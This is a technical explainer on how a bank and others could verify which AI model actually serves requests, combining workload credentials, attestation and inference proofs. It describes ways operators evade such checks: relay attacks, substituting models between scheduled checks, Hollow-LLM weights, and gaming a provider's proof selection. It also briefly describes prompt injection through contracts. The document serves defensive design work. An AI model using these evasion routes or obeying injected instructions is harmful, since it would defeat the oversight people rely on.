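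#### Letting the client check each step

The *Maverick* protocol, which shares its name with the Llama model, takes a different approach from FlashProve. The server performs the large multiplications, and the client checks the results as they arrive, using stored summaries of the weights. For a Llama 4 model with about 400 gigabytes of weights, the client stores 3.3 gigabytes. The server does no extra computation, but the client has to take part throughout the request.

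| Scheme | Models tested | What the checker needs | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | Commitment and proof | Ordinary floating-point serving and long texts |
| DeepProve, by Gailly and colleagues | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | Commitment and proof | Speed |
| Random paths, by Anchuri and colleagues | ResNet-18 and Llama-2-7B | Commitment and revealed values | Secrecy, and protection against arbitrary cheating |
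| Activation fingerprints, as in *TOPLOC* | Open language models | Weights, full prompt and answer | Use with closed models |
| Client checks, as in *Maverick* | Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 | Stored summaries of the weights | A client that only receives answers |

### Proving one request in 1,000

A provider can reduce the cost by proving only a random sample of its answers. If it proves a fraction p of requests and each proof costs k times as much as processing the prompt, the added cost is pk. For FlashProve, with p = 0.001 and k between 70 and 95, this is

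0.001 × 70 = 7%, up to 0.001 × 95 = 9.5%

of the compute spent on prompts.

Suppose the provider uses another model for a fraction s of its answers, and a fraction p of all answers is checked at random. The substitution is detected only when a substituted answer is checked, which happens with probability ps per request. If p = 0.1% and s = 1%, that probability is 1 in 100,000, so the first detection takes about 100,000 requests on average.

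| Share of answers substituted | Average requests before a catch | Requests for a 95% chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 300,000 |

In every row, the provider substitutes about 1,000 answers on average before one is checked, because each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection. A provider that handles ten million requests a day and substitutes 1% of the answers would fail about 100 checks daily. But if the bank sent only 200 requests a day and relied on its own checks, it would wait an average of 500 days for the first failed check at the same substitution rate. Small customers would therefore benefit from a shared audit whose results everyone can see.

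The bank could also ask for a proof of every answer. At 110 tokens per second, 200 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take about half an hour on one H100. Even a large percentage overhead may cost little for a low-volume service whose mistakes are expensive.

Spot checks work best against a provider that wants to cut costs. If the provider saves g on each substituted answer and pays a penalty F when caught, cheating loses money on average once pF exceeds g, where p is the probability that an answer is checked. If one answer in a thousand is checked and each substitution saves one cent, any penalty above $10 is enough. Spot checks are much less effective against someone who wants to alter one particular contract review, because that review has a 99.9% chance of not being checked. Even if it is checked, the bank might act on it before the check exposes the change.

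### Committing before the selection

All these calculations assume that the provider is bound to its answer before it learns which answers will be checked. Otherwise it could cheat on all the others, as it could with recognisable test questions. The order should therefore be:

1. The provider returns the answer with a signed record of the request and response.
2. Someone outside its control selects requests at random.
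3. The provider proves the selected answers by a deadline, and a missing proof counts as a failure.

If a protocol checks recorded activations, the provider must commit to those as well. Otherwise it could wait for the challenge and make up values that pass the check. Researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and LambdaClass use the same principle in CommitLLM, a commit-and-audit protocol for open-weight models that lets the provider keep serving the model on GPUs as it normally does.

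Using a hash of the provider's own commitment to select which parts of the calculation to check isn't always safe, because the provider could make small changes to the commitment until the hash selected parts that were correct. Song cites a sampling system by Lim and Yong in which a provider could do this in 12.5 milliseconds, so the system needs an outside source of randomness.

FlashProve-Next can instead take enough samples to make repeated attempts useless. If at least half of the calculation is wrong, 105 random samples all miss the errors with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even 2^64 attempts would then succeed with a probability of no more than

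2^64 × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹

Song takes 105 samples from each of three groups, which gives the total of 315.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A provider could commit to a cheap model, call it `gpt-5.6-terra` and produce valid proofs for it. Ticong therefore advises customers to get the commitment from a trusted party that vouches for the model's identity. For M, the bank could create the commitment from its own copy of the weights. For a closed model, someone with access to the weights would have to confirm that the commitment belongs to the model that evaluators tested, and the bank would have to record that commitment as its approved reference.

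Knowing the architecture doesn't confirm that the committed weights are those of the advertised model. Song describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider commits to a large network whose weights are mostly zeros or have a simple structure. The network has as many parameters as advertised, but the provider can run it cheaply. The provider's proofs are still valid because the answers come from the committed weights.

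The proof must also cover the right request and the whole answer. When Liao and colleagues attached service information to a generic proof, the proof stayed valid after they altered that information in six different ways. Their own system ties each proof to a request identifier, the committed weights, the numerical settings and the verifier. FlashProve's main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, leaving the other tokens in a reply unchecked. The team also tested checking every reply token and found no measurable difference in speed, so the bank should require proofs that cover the whole reply.

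A proof can be correct even when the answer is wrong. If M's review misses an unusual clause, the hosting company can still prove that M produced that review. Liao and colleagues don't claim that a proof shows a model is well trained or unbiased. The bank still needs the risk team's error rates to decide how far to rely on M's reviews.

The proof also does not identify the service that sent it. Anyone who holds M's weights and the data behind the commitment could make a valid proof on any machine, including one that the bank has never authorised to read its contracts. The loan system would still need the service's SVID to verify where the review came from.

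## How can both checks feed one access decision?

The loan system can combine the two checks by requiring the credential and the model evidence to contain the same key and belong to the same session. If it checked them separately, a dishonest operator could present the credential from one machine and the model evidence from another. The system also has to compare both with values the bank recorded earlier.

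### Two valid proofs from two machines

Suppose an intruder controls machine A, which runs the review service with a 4-bit copy of M and holds a valid SVID. Machine B, in the bank's test environment, runs the real M in a trusted execution environment. When the loan system asks A for evidence about its model, A passes the request to B and returns B's signed answer.

The SVID chains to the bank's root key, and the evidence, which contains M's digest, chains to Intel's. Both are genuine, so the loan system wrongly treats M as the model running behind `ns/prod/sa/review`.

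This is a relay attack. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026) sets out the requirements for SEAT, the IETF working group that is adding attestation to TLS. The first requirement is a cryptographic tie between the evidence and the specific connection. The document cites CVE-2026-33697, a publicly registered software flaw, as a severe vulnerability of the kind that can arise without this tie.

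Okutomi (2026), in *A Core Acceptance Profile for Session-Bound Agent Identity*, uses the broader term "context diversion" for accepting valid material in a context other than the one the verifier intended. An attacker doesn't have to compromise a second machine to do this. The bank's customer chatbot also runs M, so its evidence is true and recent, but it describes a different service.

### Tying the evidence to the session

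The remedy is to put the session's key and a fresh random challenge inside the signed evidence:

1. The review service generates a key pair inside its trusted execution environment and obtains an SVID for the public key, K.
2. The loan system opens a TLS connection, and the service proves that it holds the private key.
3. The loan system sends a random number, n.
4. The service asks the hardware to sign its measurements together with H(n ‖ K ‖ e). Here e is a value that both ends derive from the secrets of this one connection, using a TLS feature called an exporter.
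5. The loan system computes the same hash from its own n and e and the K in the SVID, then compares it with the signed one.

Without n, the service could replay evidence from last week, when it was still running M. A relay can still work with a fresh n, because machine A can forward n to machine B and return B's evidence in milliseconds. Comparing keys stops the relay, because B's evidence contains B's key, which differs from the one in A's certificate. A service may use the same key on many connections, so the value e limits the evidence to one of them.

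The measured program must insert its own key, never one that a caller supplies. Otherwise, A could get B to sign evidence containing A's key. The private key must also stay inside the protected hardware, because an operator who copied it from B to A could complete the handshake on A. Mihalcea's use cases therefore include evidence that nobody can export the key.

Okutomi lists seven things that a verifier may need to match. Applied to the bank, they look like this:

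| Label | What must match | What the loan system would check |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | The live session | The connection is the one it opened |
| D1 | The platform, if policy requires attestation | The evidence is genuine and acceptable |
| D2 | The link between evidence and session | The evidence contains this session's values |
| D3 | Service and environment | Production, not the test environment |
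| D4 | The workload | `ns/prod/sa/review`, not the chatbot |
| D5 | The task | The loan application under review |
| D6 | Permission | The service may submit reviews but not approve loans |

The model has no row of its own and attestation is optional, so the bank would have to add M's digest to the platform check or to its own policy.

Okutomi also separates observed values, which the other side supplies, from expected values, which the verifier must get from its own trusted policy. If the service's message contains both a digest and a statement that the digest is approved, the loan system should use only the digest and check its own policy to see whether that digest is approved. Okutomi's draft is an individual submission that the IETF hasn't adopted, but the distinction applies to any of the designs below.

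### Issuing the name only after attestation

The bank could make the model check a condition for getting the SVID. Novak, Deshpande and Birkholz (2025), in *Remote Attestation for Trustworthy Workload Identity*, describe four ways to do this. In three of them the workload generates its own key and includes proof of possession in its evidence. These differ in who carries the messages:

- In mechanism A, the workload sends its evidence to a verifier, which then obtains the credential from the issuing authority.
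- In mechanism B, the workload takes the verifier's result to the authority itself.
- In mechanism C, the workload sends everything to the authority, which consults the verifier.

Mechanism D reverses the order. The workload's owner prepares the certificate in advance and leaves the private key in a key store, which releases the key only after attestation succeeds. The certificate is public, so a server running the wrong model could obtain it but couldn't use it without the key.

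With any of these, a review service that restarted with the 4-bit copy would get no usable SVID if the evidence covers the weights. Novak and colleagues define a workload as only the parts of the software and configuration that attestation covers. They give an AI model as an example, but a deployment that measures the server program and leaves out M's files would still meet their definition.

The loan system wouldn't need any changes. *Trustworthy Enrollment of Secure Credentials* (Novak, Richardson and Birkholz, 2026) describes a design for this case, where the receiving service predates attestation and its owner can't easily change it. A credential broker examines the evidence, and the service receives an ordinary certificate or token.

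The drawback of that convenience is that the loan system can't determine which model passed or when. It has to trust the issuer, the verifier, the hardware maker and whoever supplied the approved values. The 2026 draft also lets a broker give several workers the same private key, so that a service can grow quickly without requesting hundreds of certificates. If the bank did this, a match between the key in the evidence and the key in the SVID would show only that one of the workers had produced the evidence.

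Both drafts are unfinished. The 2025 version has no security analysis yet, and the 2026 version leaves parts of the protocol to be decided.

### Putting the evidence in the token

An issuer can instead write the attestation result into the credential. *Carrying Remote Attestation Evidence in Workload Identity Tokens (WIT)* (Liu, Zhu and Jin, 2026) adds fields to the token that WIMSE workloads present for the type of trusted execution environment, its measurement registers and, optionally, an address where the recipient can fetch the full evidence.

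There is no separate field for a model. On Intel TDX, the fourth register covers the application and what it does while running, so the server program could add M's digest there. But the loan system can't read M's digest out of the register. It has to compare the register's whole value with one the bank worked out in advance, or fetch the full evidence with its log.

Liu and colleagues call these options the fast path and the deep path. They expect most requests to use the fast path and recommend the deep path for high-value operations such as financial transactions, which presumably include the bank's loan decisions. On the fast path, the loan system receives measurements but relies on the issuer's claim that they are genuine.

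The draft also relies on the issuer to have checked that the key used in the session came from the measured environment. A DPoP proof ties the token to one request and one key, but the draft defines no cryptographic link between that key and the measurements. The draft is also unclear about who makes the token, which matters because the measurements would prove nothing if the workload could write them itself. Its workflow has the workload construct the token, while its threat model relies on a trusted issuer.

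In the draft's example the token is valid for 3,600 seconds, so the loan system could be reading hour-old measurements.

### Sending separate proofs to a policy engine

The third option keeps the proofs separate and lets the loan system join them. Reddy and Ritz (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Attestation*, send three headers with each web request:

| Header | Signed by | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
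| Workload Identity Token | The identity server | The workload's name and public key |
| Workload Proof Token | The workload | Possession of the private key, for this request |
| Workload Evidence | The trusted execution environment | The state of the platform and the protection of the same key |

All three headers contain the same public key. The proof token's unique number also serves as the challenge in the evidence, which ties the evidence to a single request. When the review service submits a review, the loan system verifies the first two headers and passes the evidence, the number and the key to a verifier. The verifier checks whether the number and the key match those in the evidence, and the loan system applies its own policy to the result.

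In a variant, the workload contacts the verifier first and sends the verifier's signed result instead of the raw evidence. The loan system then makes the two comparisons itself.

The link survives a gateway because everything travels in headers, whereas a connection value such as e would be lost. A malicious gateway could remove the evidence header, so Reddy and Ritz require recipients that need attestation under their policy to reject any request without that header.

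The workload chooses the challenge in this design, so the freshness of the evidence depends on the loan system's replay checks on the proof token. The evidence also has to include M's digest, but the draft requires only the public key and a description of how the hardware protects the private key.

| Design | Whom the loan system must trust | What it can see | Age of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
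| Credential only after attestation | Hardware maker, verifier, issuer and suppliers of approved values | An ordinary SVID | Up to the SVID's lifetime, or more if the issuer reuses results |
| Measurements in the token | The same, except that it can set its own approved values | Measurements, and the full evidence if it fetches it | At least the age of the token |
| Separate proofs | Hardware maker, identity server and verifier | Name, key and evidence or a verifier's result | Collected for each request |

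Separate proofs suit the loan system best because its team can change its software and needs to know which model wrote each review. The two methods are compatible, so the bank could also use attestation at issuance to protect its older systems.

### What has been tested

*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes an architecture that combines several of these layers for AI agents. Each agent gets an SVID and exchanges it for a short-lived OAuth token that permits one class of action. The token is tied to the measurement of a trusted execution environment, so a compromised host can't reuse it elsewhere. In Sharma's healthcare example, the environment renews its attestation every 60 seconds, and all actions stop if renewal fails.

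But the measurement covers the program that enforces the rules. The model runs on an untrusted GPU and passes its token scores to that program, which blocks any token the policy forbids. In Sharma's example, the policy caps a chemotherapy drug at 0.75 mg/m². The same cap would apply to a substituted model, but nothing in the design would reveal the switch, and the new model could recommend a wrong dose below the cap.

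Sharma tested the logic with a model checker, a program that explores every state a small formal description can reach. It found no violations in 324 distinct states. The description has variables for the policy, the action, the network, the decision and the position in the grammar, but none for credentials or weights, so the result doesn't show whether the two identities are joined correctly. Sharma hasn't yet measured the system on protected hardware, and less than a millisecond per check is a design goal.

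Coslett's work adds the model's identity to the access decision. *Composable Model Identity*, listed in the catalogue published with *Agent Identity Is Not Model Identity*, is about "structural attestations in the enterprise identity stack". A signed measurement of the model becomes an input alongside the usual credentials. The practical evidence for combining them is the live test in his companion note.

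That test shows that a policy engine can act on both kinds of evidence. But its three substitutions don't appear to include relaying genuine evidence from another machine, the attack that the session link has to stop.

### The bank's rule

Let w be the name in the SVID, m the model reference in the evidence, and t the time when the measured program last established which weights it was using. The loan system admits the service only if all of these are true:

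```
1. w is on the approved list
2. m is enrolled for w
3. now − t < T
4. the key in the SVID = the key proven in this session
                       = the key in the evidence
5. the evidence contains this session's challenge
```

The second condition includes "enrolled for w" because the bank may have approved other models for other services. A small model that is good enough for the chatbot shouldn't be allowed to review contracts.

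The third condition is easy to get wrong, since a fresh signature can cover an old measurement. If the server program hashed M at startup and could load other weights later, it could sign the startup digest together with a challenge it received a second ago. Damodaran (2026), in *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity*, requires a new challenge for each attestation and recommends accepting evidence for no more than 300 seconds, but acknowledges that the protocol doesn't detect weights replaced after enrolment. If the program can load only M, or records every load, t can be the moment of signing.

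| Situation | Condition that fails |
|---|---|
| An unknown server runs M in genuine protected hardware | 1 |
| The review service runs the 4-bit copy and reports it | 2 |
| The service presents yesterday's evidence | 3 and 5 |
| Machine A relays evidence from machine B | 4 |
| The service sends no evidence | 2 to 5 |

A missing or unreadable item counts as a failure, so an outage at the verifier would also stop the reviews. The bank can send the contracts to its human reviewers until the verifier recovers. The same rule might be much harder for a hospital or power grid operator to accept.

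### How long a replaced model keeps access

The rule gives the strongest protection when the loan system applies it to every review. Suppose instead that a monitor checks the model every 5 minutes, and the issuer grants 60-minute tokens as long as the last check passed. The loan system sees only the token. The worst case runs as follows:

- At 12:00:00 the model passes its check.
- At 12:00:01 an engineer replaces it.
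- At 12:04:59 the service obtains a new token on the strength of the 12:00 check.
- At 12:05:00 the next check fails, and the issuer stops granting tokens.
- At 13:04:59 the last token expires.

The replaced model has kept its access for almost 65 minutes. In general, the limit is the interval between checks plus the lifetime of a token:

5 + 60 = 65 minutes

If the service handles 200 reviews in an eight-hour day, or 25 an hour, the wrong model could write about 27 of them. Shortening the token helps far more than checking more often:

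| Arrangement | Longest access after a replacement |
|---|---|
| Check every 5 minutes, 60-minute token | 65 minutes |
| Check every minute, 60-minute token | 61 minutes |
| New check before each 60-minute token | 60 minutes |
| Check every 5 minutes, 5-minute token | 10 minutes |
| Check every 5 minutes, and a failure cancels existing tokens | 5 minutes, plus the time the cancellation takes to arrive |
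| New evidence with every review | The time between producing the evidence and writing the review |

With 5-minute tokens, the wrong model could write roughly four reviews. More frequent checks also add more overhead. Coslett's measurement takes about six seconds of GPU time, so running it every minute would occupy a tenth of one GPU. Sharma puts a round of remote attestation at 200 milliseconds or more, which is short compared with the time a language model needs to review a contract.

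These limits assume that the loan system checks the token for every review. If it checked only when the service connected, the replaced model could keep working until the connection closed. The loan system should close old connections or require new evidence on them. Mihalcea's goals include requiring new evidence on a schedule or on demand, and one use case calls for it before a high-impact action such as a payment.

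The limits also hold only if the next check detects the replacement. An operator who knows the schedule could load M just before each check and remove it afterwards. Checks at unpredictable times make this riskier for the operator, but Mihalcea concludes that frequent attestation can't entirely eliminate the gap between check and use. A server program that has no function for changing models prevents this swapping.

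### Enrolling, updating and revoking a model

All of this depends on the list of approved models. The bank's entry for M might look like this:

```
Workload:     spiffe://bank.example/ns/prod/sa/review
Model:        sha256:7c1e...  (weights, tokenizer, configuration)
Program:      measurements of the approved server image
Approved by:  model risk team
Status:       active
```

No single party can supply all these values. Novak and colleagues expect several organisations to provide reference values for the components they vouch for, and the workload's owner to decide which combinations are valid. For the bank, M's developer can vouch for the weights, Intel for the platform and the bank's build team for the server image. The risk team should approve the combination, because it tested the model. If the engineers who deploy the service could also edit the list, they could replace M and add the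 replacement to it themselves.

Sharma similarly has policy writers keep their signing keys outside the protected environment, so a compromised enforcement program can't approve its own rules.

#### Adding an update

Suppose the bank decides to use the 4-bit copy after all. The risk team tests it on loan contracts, records its digest and adds a second entry for the same workload. If the server program accepts only M's digest, the build team also has to produce a new image, whose measurements go into the new entry. Both entries stay active while the bank moves its servers to the new model. The risk team then retires the old entry.

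The SPIFFE ID doesn't change. Novak and colleagues treat this as a goal because it lets other systems keep their access rules through any authorised update or rollback. Both models share the ID during the changeover, so the loan system should store the digest with each review.

A person needs to review an unknown digest. Damodaran's protocol defines an error for a model hash that isn't approved, and the remedy it lists is to update the approved list. That is right if someone forgot to enrol a legitimate update, but if the model was substituted, it would approve the substitute.

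#### Revoking an old model

Unless somebody retires the old entry, the old model remains approved, and an operator could go back to a version with a known fault and still pass every check.

Suppose the risk team discovers that M overlooks a certain type of penalty clause. How quickly the bank can act depends on what the loan system sees:

- With separate proofs, the team changes M's status to revoked, and the next review from M fails the second condition.
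- With measurements in the token, the loan system can compare them with a list of revoked values, as Liu and colleagues suggest. Existing tokens then stop working as soon as the loan system has the new list.
- With an ordinary SVID, the loan system can't tell which servers run M. The bank can stop issuing credentials and wait for the old ones to expire, or cancel the certificates of the affected servers. Blocking the name would be faster, but it would also shut out servers that already run the replacement.

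If several workers share a private key, the bank has to replace the key as well, since cancelling the certificate would affect them all.

Sharma's design includes an emergency revocation signal that forces every environment to attest again at once. An attacker could forge the signal to keep the service permanently busy, or block it to keep an outdated policy in force. Sharma therefore requires the policy authority to sign each signal and accepts at most one per half epoch, or every 30 seconds in the healthcare example. Neither measure helps if an attacker blocks the signal, so the bank still needs short token lifetimes.

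## Which deployments need both checks?

A deployment needs both checks if it trusts a service with private data or permissions and also relies on test results for one particular model. The bank's review service meets both conditions, because it reads borrowers' contracts and the risk team measured error rates only for M. Many deployments meet only one condition. A researcher who sends public exam questions to an open model needs to know which model answers, but isn't sending the server any private data. A team that sorts support emails has to protect its customers' data, but may not care which model does the sorting.

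### What goes wrong when one check is missing

| | M is running | Another model is running |
|---|---|---|
| The real review service | The reviews have the error rates that the risk team measured | The service overlooks a penalty clause that M would have flagged, and the bank signs the contract |
| An impostor | The reviews are good, but the impostor copies every borrower's contract | The impostor copies the contracts and also hides clauses that benefit an accomplice |

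An SVID check rejects the impostor whichever model it runs. A model check rejects the wrong model whoever runs it.

M's weights are public, so an intruder could download them and set up a server. If the intruder also changed the address where the loan system sends contracts, the server would receive them all. Its weights would match the bank's digest, and its answers would pass any test. Otsuka and colleagues point out that people can copy weights and run them in many places at once, so only a tie to the hardware makes one instance unique. The intruder's server fails only because it has no SVID for `ns/prod/sa/review`.

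The impostor doesn't need the weights of a closed model, because it could forward the bank's questions to OpenAI from its own account, return the genuine answers and keep a copy of both. A test of the answers would correctly identify the model as `gpt-5.6-terra`.

The two checks cover different faults, so neither can make up for a weakness in the other. An operator who wants to run a cheaper model only has to get past the model check, and a stronger certificate wouldn't make that any harder.

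### An operator that serves its own model

The bank runs M itself, so the loan system's team mainly worries about mistakes by the engineers who deploy the review service. According to *From Models to Services*, deployments in an environment that the customer controls or audits are common in finance, healthcare and government.

This is the easiest case, because the bank has the weights, the server's code and the machines. An SVID and a digest check in the program that loads M are enough to catch mistakes, provided the program can't add adapters or load other weights later. The bank needs attested hardware only if it also distrusts its administrators or a cloud company.

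AI developers have the same problem with their own models. The summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that they have an incentive to build verifiable inference because it would help protect deployed models against insiders and tampering. They might develop such checks even if no customer asked.

### A customer who buys through an intermediary

A reseller's customer has to worry about both the reseller and its supplier. The reseller's TLS certificate identifies its endpoint but not the company that runs the model. The reseller can also read every prompt, even if it serves the right model.

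*From Models to Services* defines what such a customer is paying for as service integrity. Let M* be the model in the contract and S the service that answers. For every request x, two conditions must hold:

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

c(S, x) = π(τ_S(x))

In the first, D is the distance between the two distributions of answers, and ε is the difference that both sides accept as a harmless effect of hardware and batching. In the second, τ_S(x) is the number of tokens the service actually consumed, π is the published price, and c is the bill.

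The billing condition covers more than model identity. A reseller could serve the right model but charge for 5,000 hidden reasoning tokens when the model produced 3,000. Hidden tokens often outnumber the tokens in the answer by more than ten to one, so an overcount could make up most of the bill. A system called CoIn can check the count if the provider cooperates, but it can't confirm that the hidden tokens came from the model in the contract.

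Customers can do little on their own against a dishonest provider or intermediary. The survey examines 50 defences, of which 20 address this threat. Customers can deploy six of those 20 without the provider's help. Five only disguise the prompt, and the sixth is the equality test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin. All ten defences that use cryptography or protected hardware against the provider need the provider's cooperation.

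The simplest remedy is often to buy from the developer or through a documented channel, which removes the unknown intermediary, though the customer still has to trust the developer. If the model has open weights, the customer can test the answers, which usually exposes an unrelated model but not a copy with rounded weights.

### An evaluator who tested a model before its release

Suppose an outside laboratory tests a model for dangerous abilities, and the developer then releases a product under the same name. The results apply to the product only if it runs the model the laboratory tested. Proving which version of a model is running received considerable attention at the *AViD Workshop 2026*, and the workshop's summary describes it as technically tractable and commercially useful.

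The evaluator needs a reference from the day of the test, such as a weight commitment, and later evidence from the public service. The later evidence needs both checks because a developer could keep the tested model on an endpoint reserved for evaluators while the public used another version. A model check on the reserved endpoint would pass, so the evaluator must confirm that the evidence comes from the production service. The evaluator should also select ordinary users' requests at random, since a provider might recognise the evaluator's account.

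Participants in one workshop session discussed how to log a model's inputs and outputs securely, so that someone could later recompute a sample. Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype that deals with the small variations that make exact recomputation difficult.

Confidentiality complicates these checks because the developer doesn't want to hand over its weights and the evaluator may not want to reveal its questions, especially if they contain classified information. Koen van der Veen of OpenMined described audits in which neither side has to share this material. Protected hardware could support such audits, but according to the workshop's May 2026 summary, current versions are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

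The evaluator also has to decide what to do about updates, since repeating every test after every change to the weights would be expensive.

### Approval that allows planned changes

Medical regulators face this update problem already. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan when they apply to sell an AI-enabled device. If FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

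- A description of each planned change, including whether it happens automatically and whether every device receives the same one.
- A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version, with acceptance criteria that the manufacturer sets in advance.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

FDA's 2025 edition keeps these three parts.

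The test data must be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites. The manufacturer compares the changed device with both the original and the most recent version. If the new version fails because of the plan itself, the manufacturer has to record the failure and leave the change out. FDA also recommends telling users about changes, for example through a version history.

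The law behind the guidance is binding, although the guidance itself isn't. A significant change outside the plan probably requires a new application. A departure from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction.

These records describe the version that the manufacturer tested, but someone still has to confirm that a device in a particular hospital has loaded it. A manufacturer could do this by adding a weights digest to each release record and having the device check its weights against the digest at every load. One digest would be enough for a model that never changes. But FDA allows plans that adapt a device to a clinical site or an individual patient, so the manufacturer might need a separate approved digest for each site or patient.

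The manufacturer can't do this if its device depends on another company's closed model. In August 2026, FDA asked for comments on this and other problems in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which sets no policy. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates of such models, and gives contracts and technical controls as examples. An undetected update could matter because, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes, the underlying model may influence which requests a device refuses and how it formats its output.

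The paper also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information about their models with FDA, which device manufacturers could then cite with permission. Covington mentions that the filing could include model cards, but a weight commitment would be more useful for checking identity. For now the question is about future products. MedTech Dive reported after the paper's release that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

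### States that verify an agreement

Suppose two rival states agree to deploy powerful models widely only after both have accepted the results of certain safety tests. Neither would trust credentials that the other's authorities issued. They might also distrust the chips, since a state could pressure a manufacturer or tamper with machines on its own territory.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem into declared and undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors have to verify that models and outputs came from the process the state described, and that the models have the required properties. They also have to account for all use of known data centres and look for hidden ones. Workload and model checks help mainly with the declared part, because even a perfect proof from one data centre gives no information about another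 that the state has concealed.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for activities that use thousands of AI chips over several months:

| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Logs of what each chip did | The states may not trust the suppliers, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with declared uses | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chips |
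| Analog sensors | Physical measurements such as power use, to check that the declared computing adds up | It probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts that may reveal a violation | Some people can lie without detection |
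| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Other parties find it hard to verify |

Unlike workload and model checks, these layers are meant to overlap. If fully built, each could verify compliance by itself, so a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the others. The *AViD Workshop 2026* summary concludes that hardware attestation from inside an adversary's data centre is unlikely to be enough on its own, and that outside measurements may be harder to manipulate.

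Most of the technology isn't ready. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems, including how to use the traffic between chips to prove that a cluster ran only the declared work. They expect states to be able to get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. The study draws on 18 expert interviews and existing research, and RAND published it as a working paper before formal peer review.

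### Are contracts and audits enough?

For a low-risk service, it may be sensible for a customer to rely on a contract that requires the provider to serve the named model and let an auditor inspect its records. The provider has a reputation to protect, and the customer can claim damages if it discovers a breach.

The weakness of relying on contracts and audits is that breaches are hard to discover. *From Models to Services* notes that a customer who sees only individual answers can't detect a substituted model or an inflated token count. An annual audit would also miss a change that lasted three weeks unless the provider had kept reliable records of it. A contract is little use against a reseller nobody can identify, which was the case for 15 of the 17 shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues found.

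Contracts still matter because most strong checks need the provider's cooperation. The survey compares seven groups of standards and regulations, including the EU AI Act and NIST's risk management framework, and finds that none requires providers to let customers verify which model processed a request. A customer who wants attestation or proofs therefore has to negotiate for them.

### Does a second check cost too much?

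The overhead depends on the method. A server can hash M during the download with almost no extra computation. Protected mode on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, adds less than 7% overhead to most language model queries, according to a study that *From Models to Services* cites, and the overhead approaches zero for larger models and longer texts. Generating a cryptographic proof of every answer still takes many times more computation than producing the answer.

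A rough calculation can show how much a check is worth. Let p be the yearly chance that the wrong model runs unnoticed, L the loss that would follow and d the share of such cases that the check would catch in time. The check pays for itself if it costs less than pdL a year. With invented values of 2%, 90% and $500,000, the limit is

0.02 × 0.9 × $500,000 = $9,000

That would pay for a digest check but probably not a specialist team to run attested hardware. A hospital with the same p and d but a possible loss of $50 million could justify spending $900,000. The hardest value to estimate is p, though the bank's own log of digests would help.

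The calculation leaves out the staff time needed to maintain the list of approved models and investigate failures. For a small team that changes models every week, that time could cost more than the computing.

Verifying closed models and their bills at production scale is still an open problem. The survey suggests combining attested server images, commitments to activations and zero-knowledge proofs. Until someone makes that combination work cheaply, many customers of closed models can't afford a strong check.

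### What if one operator controls both layers?

Suppose one administrator runs SPIRE and also edits the list of enrolled models. That person can register any server under the review service's name and approve any digest. Both checks would then pass, so the second check would add no protection against this administrator.

The objection is correct whenever all the evidence comes from the operator. At least one part of the check therefore has to be outside the operator's control. The risk team can keep the approved list, the hardware maker's key can sign the measurements, and a customer with its own copy of an open model can recompute some of the answers. The loan system also has to make its own decision under the joint access rule, or the administrator could switch the rule off.

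Even without that separation, a second check can catch honest mistakes, such as an engineer replacing M's files to free up memory. The bank should describe it as protection against accidents, so that nobody relies on it to stop a dishonest administrator.

### Can the right model still do harm?

Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related vulnerabilities at the level of the agent, where an attacker can inject instructions, steal credentials or misuse tools without changing the model. In one benchmark that *From Models to Services* describes, 24% of attacks with injected instructions succeeded against an agent that used GPT-4, and a check of the model's identity would have passed every time.

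Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists several parts of a device that could change: its underlying model, prompts, retrieval methods, guardrails, control logic and user interface. A weights digest covers only the underlying model.

Besides the weights, the bank could enrol a hash of the system prompt, the list of permitted tools and the sampling settings, and require all of them to match. This would catch an engineer who deleted the instruction to flag unusual clauses. It wouldn't stop a borrower from hiding instructions in a contract, because the service has to read contracts that nobody could have approved in advance. Limited permissions help more against that attack. The review service can submit reviews but can't approve loans, so a successful injection could produce a bad review without releasing any money.

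The model check is still useful because the risk team measured M with a particular prompt and settings, and changing the model, prompt or settings makes those measurements less reliable.

### Matching the check to the distrust

Each row below gives the simplest arrangement that addresses the stated concern, assuming the provider cooperates where a check requires it.

| Who distrusts whom | What they fear | Workload check | Model check |
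|---|---|---|---|
| A service owner distrusts strangers on the network | Stolen data or forged results | SVID with mutual TLS | None |
| A researcher with public data distrusts the host of an open model | An unrelated model | The host's ordinary TLS certificate | A test of the answers |
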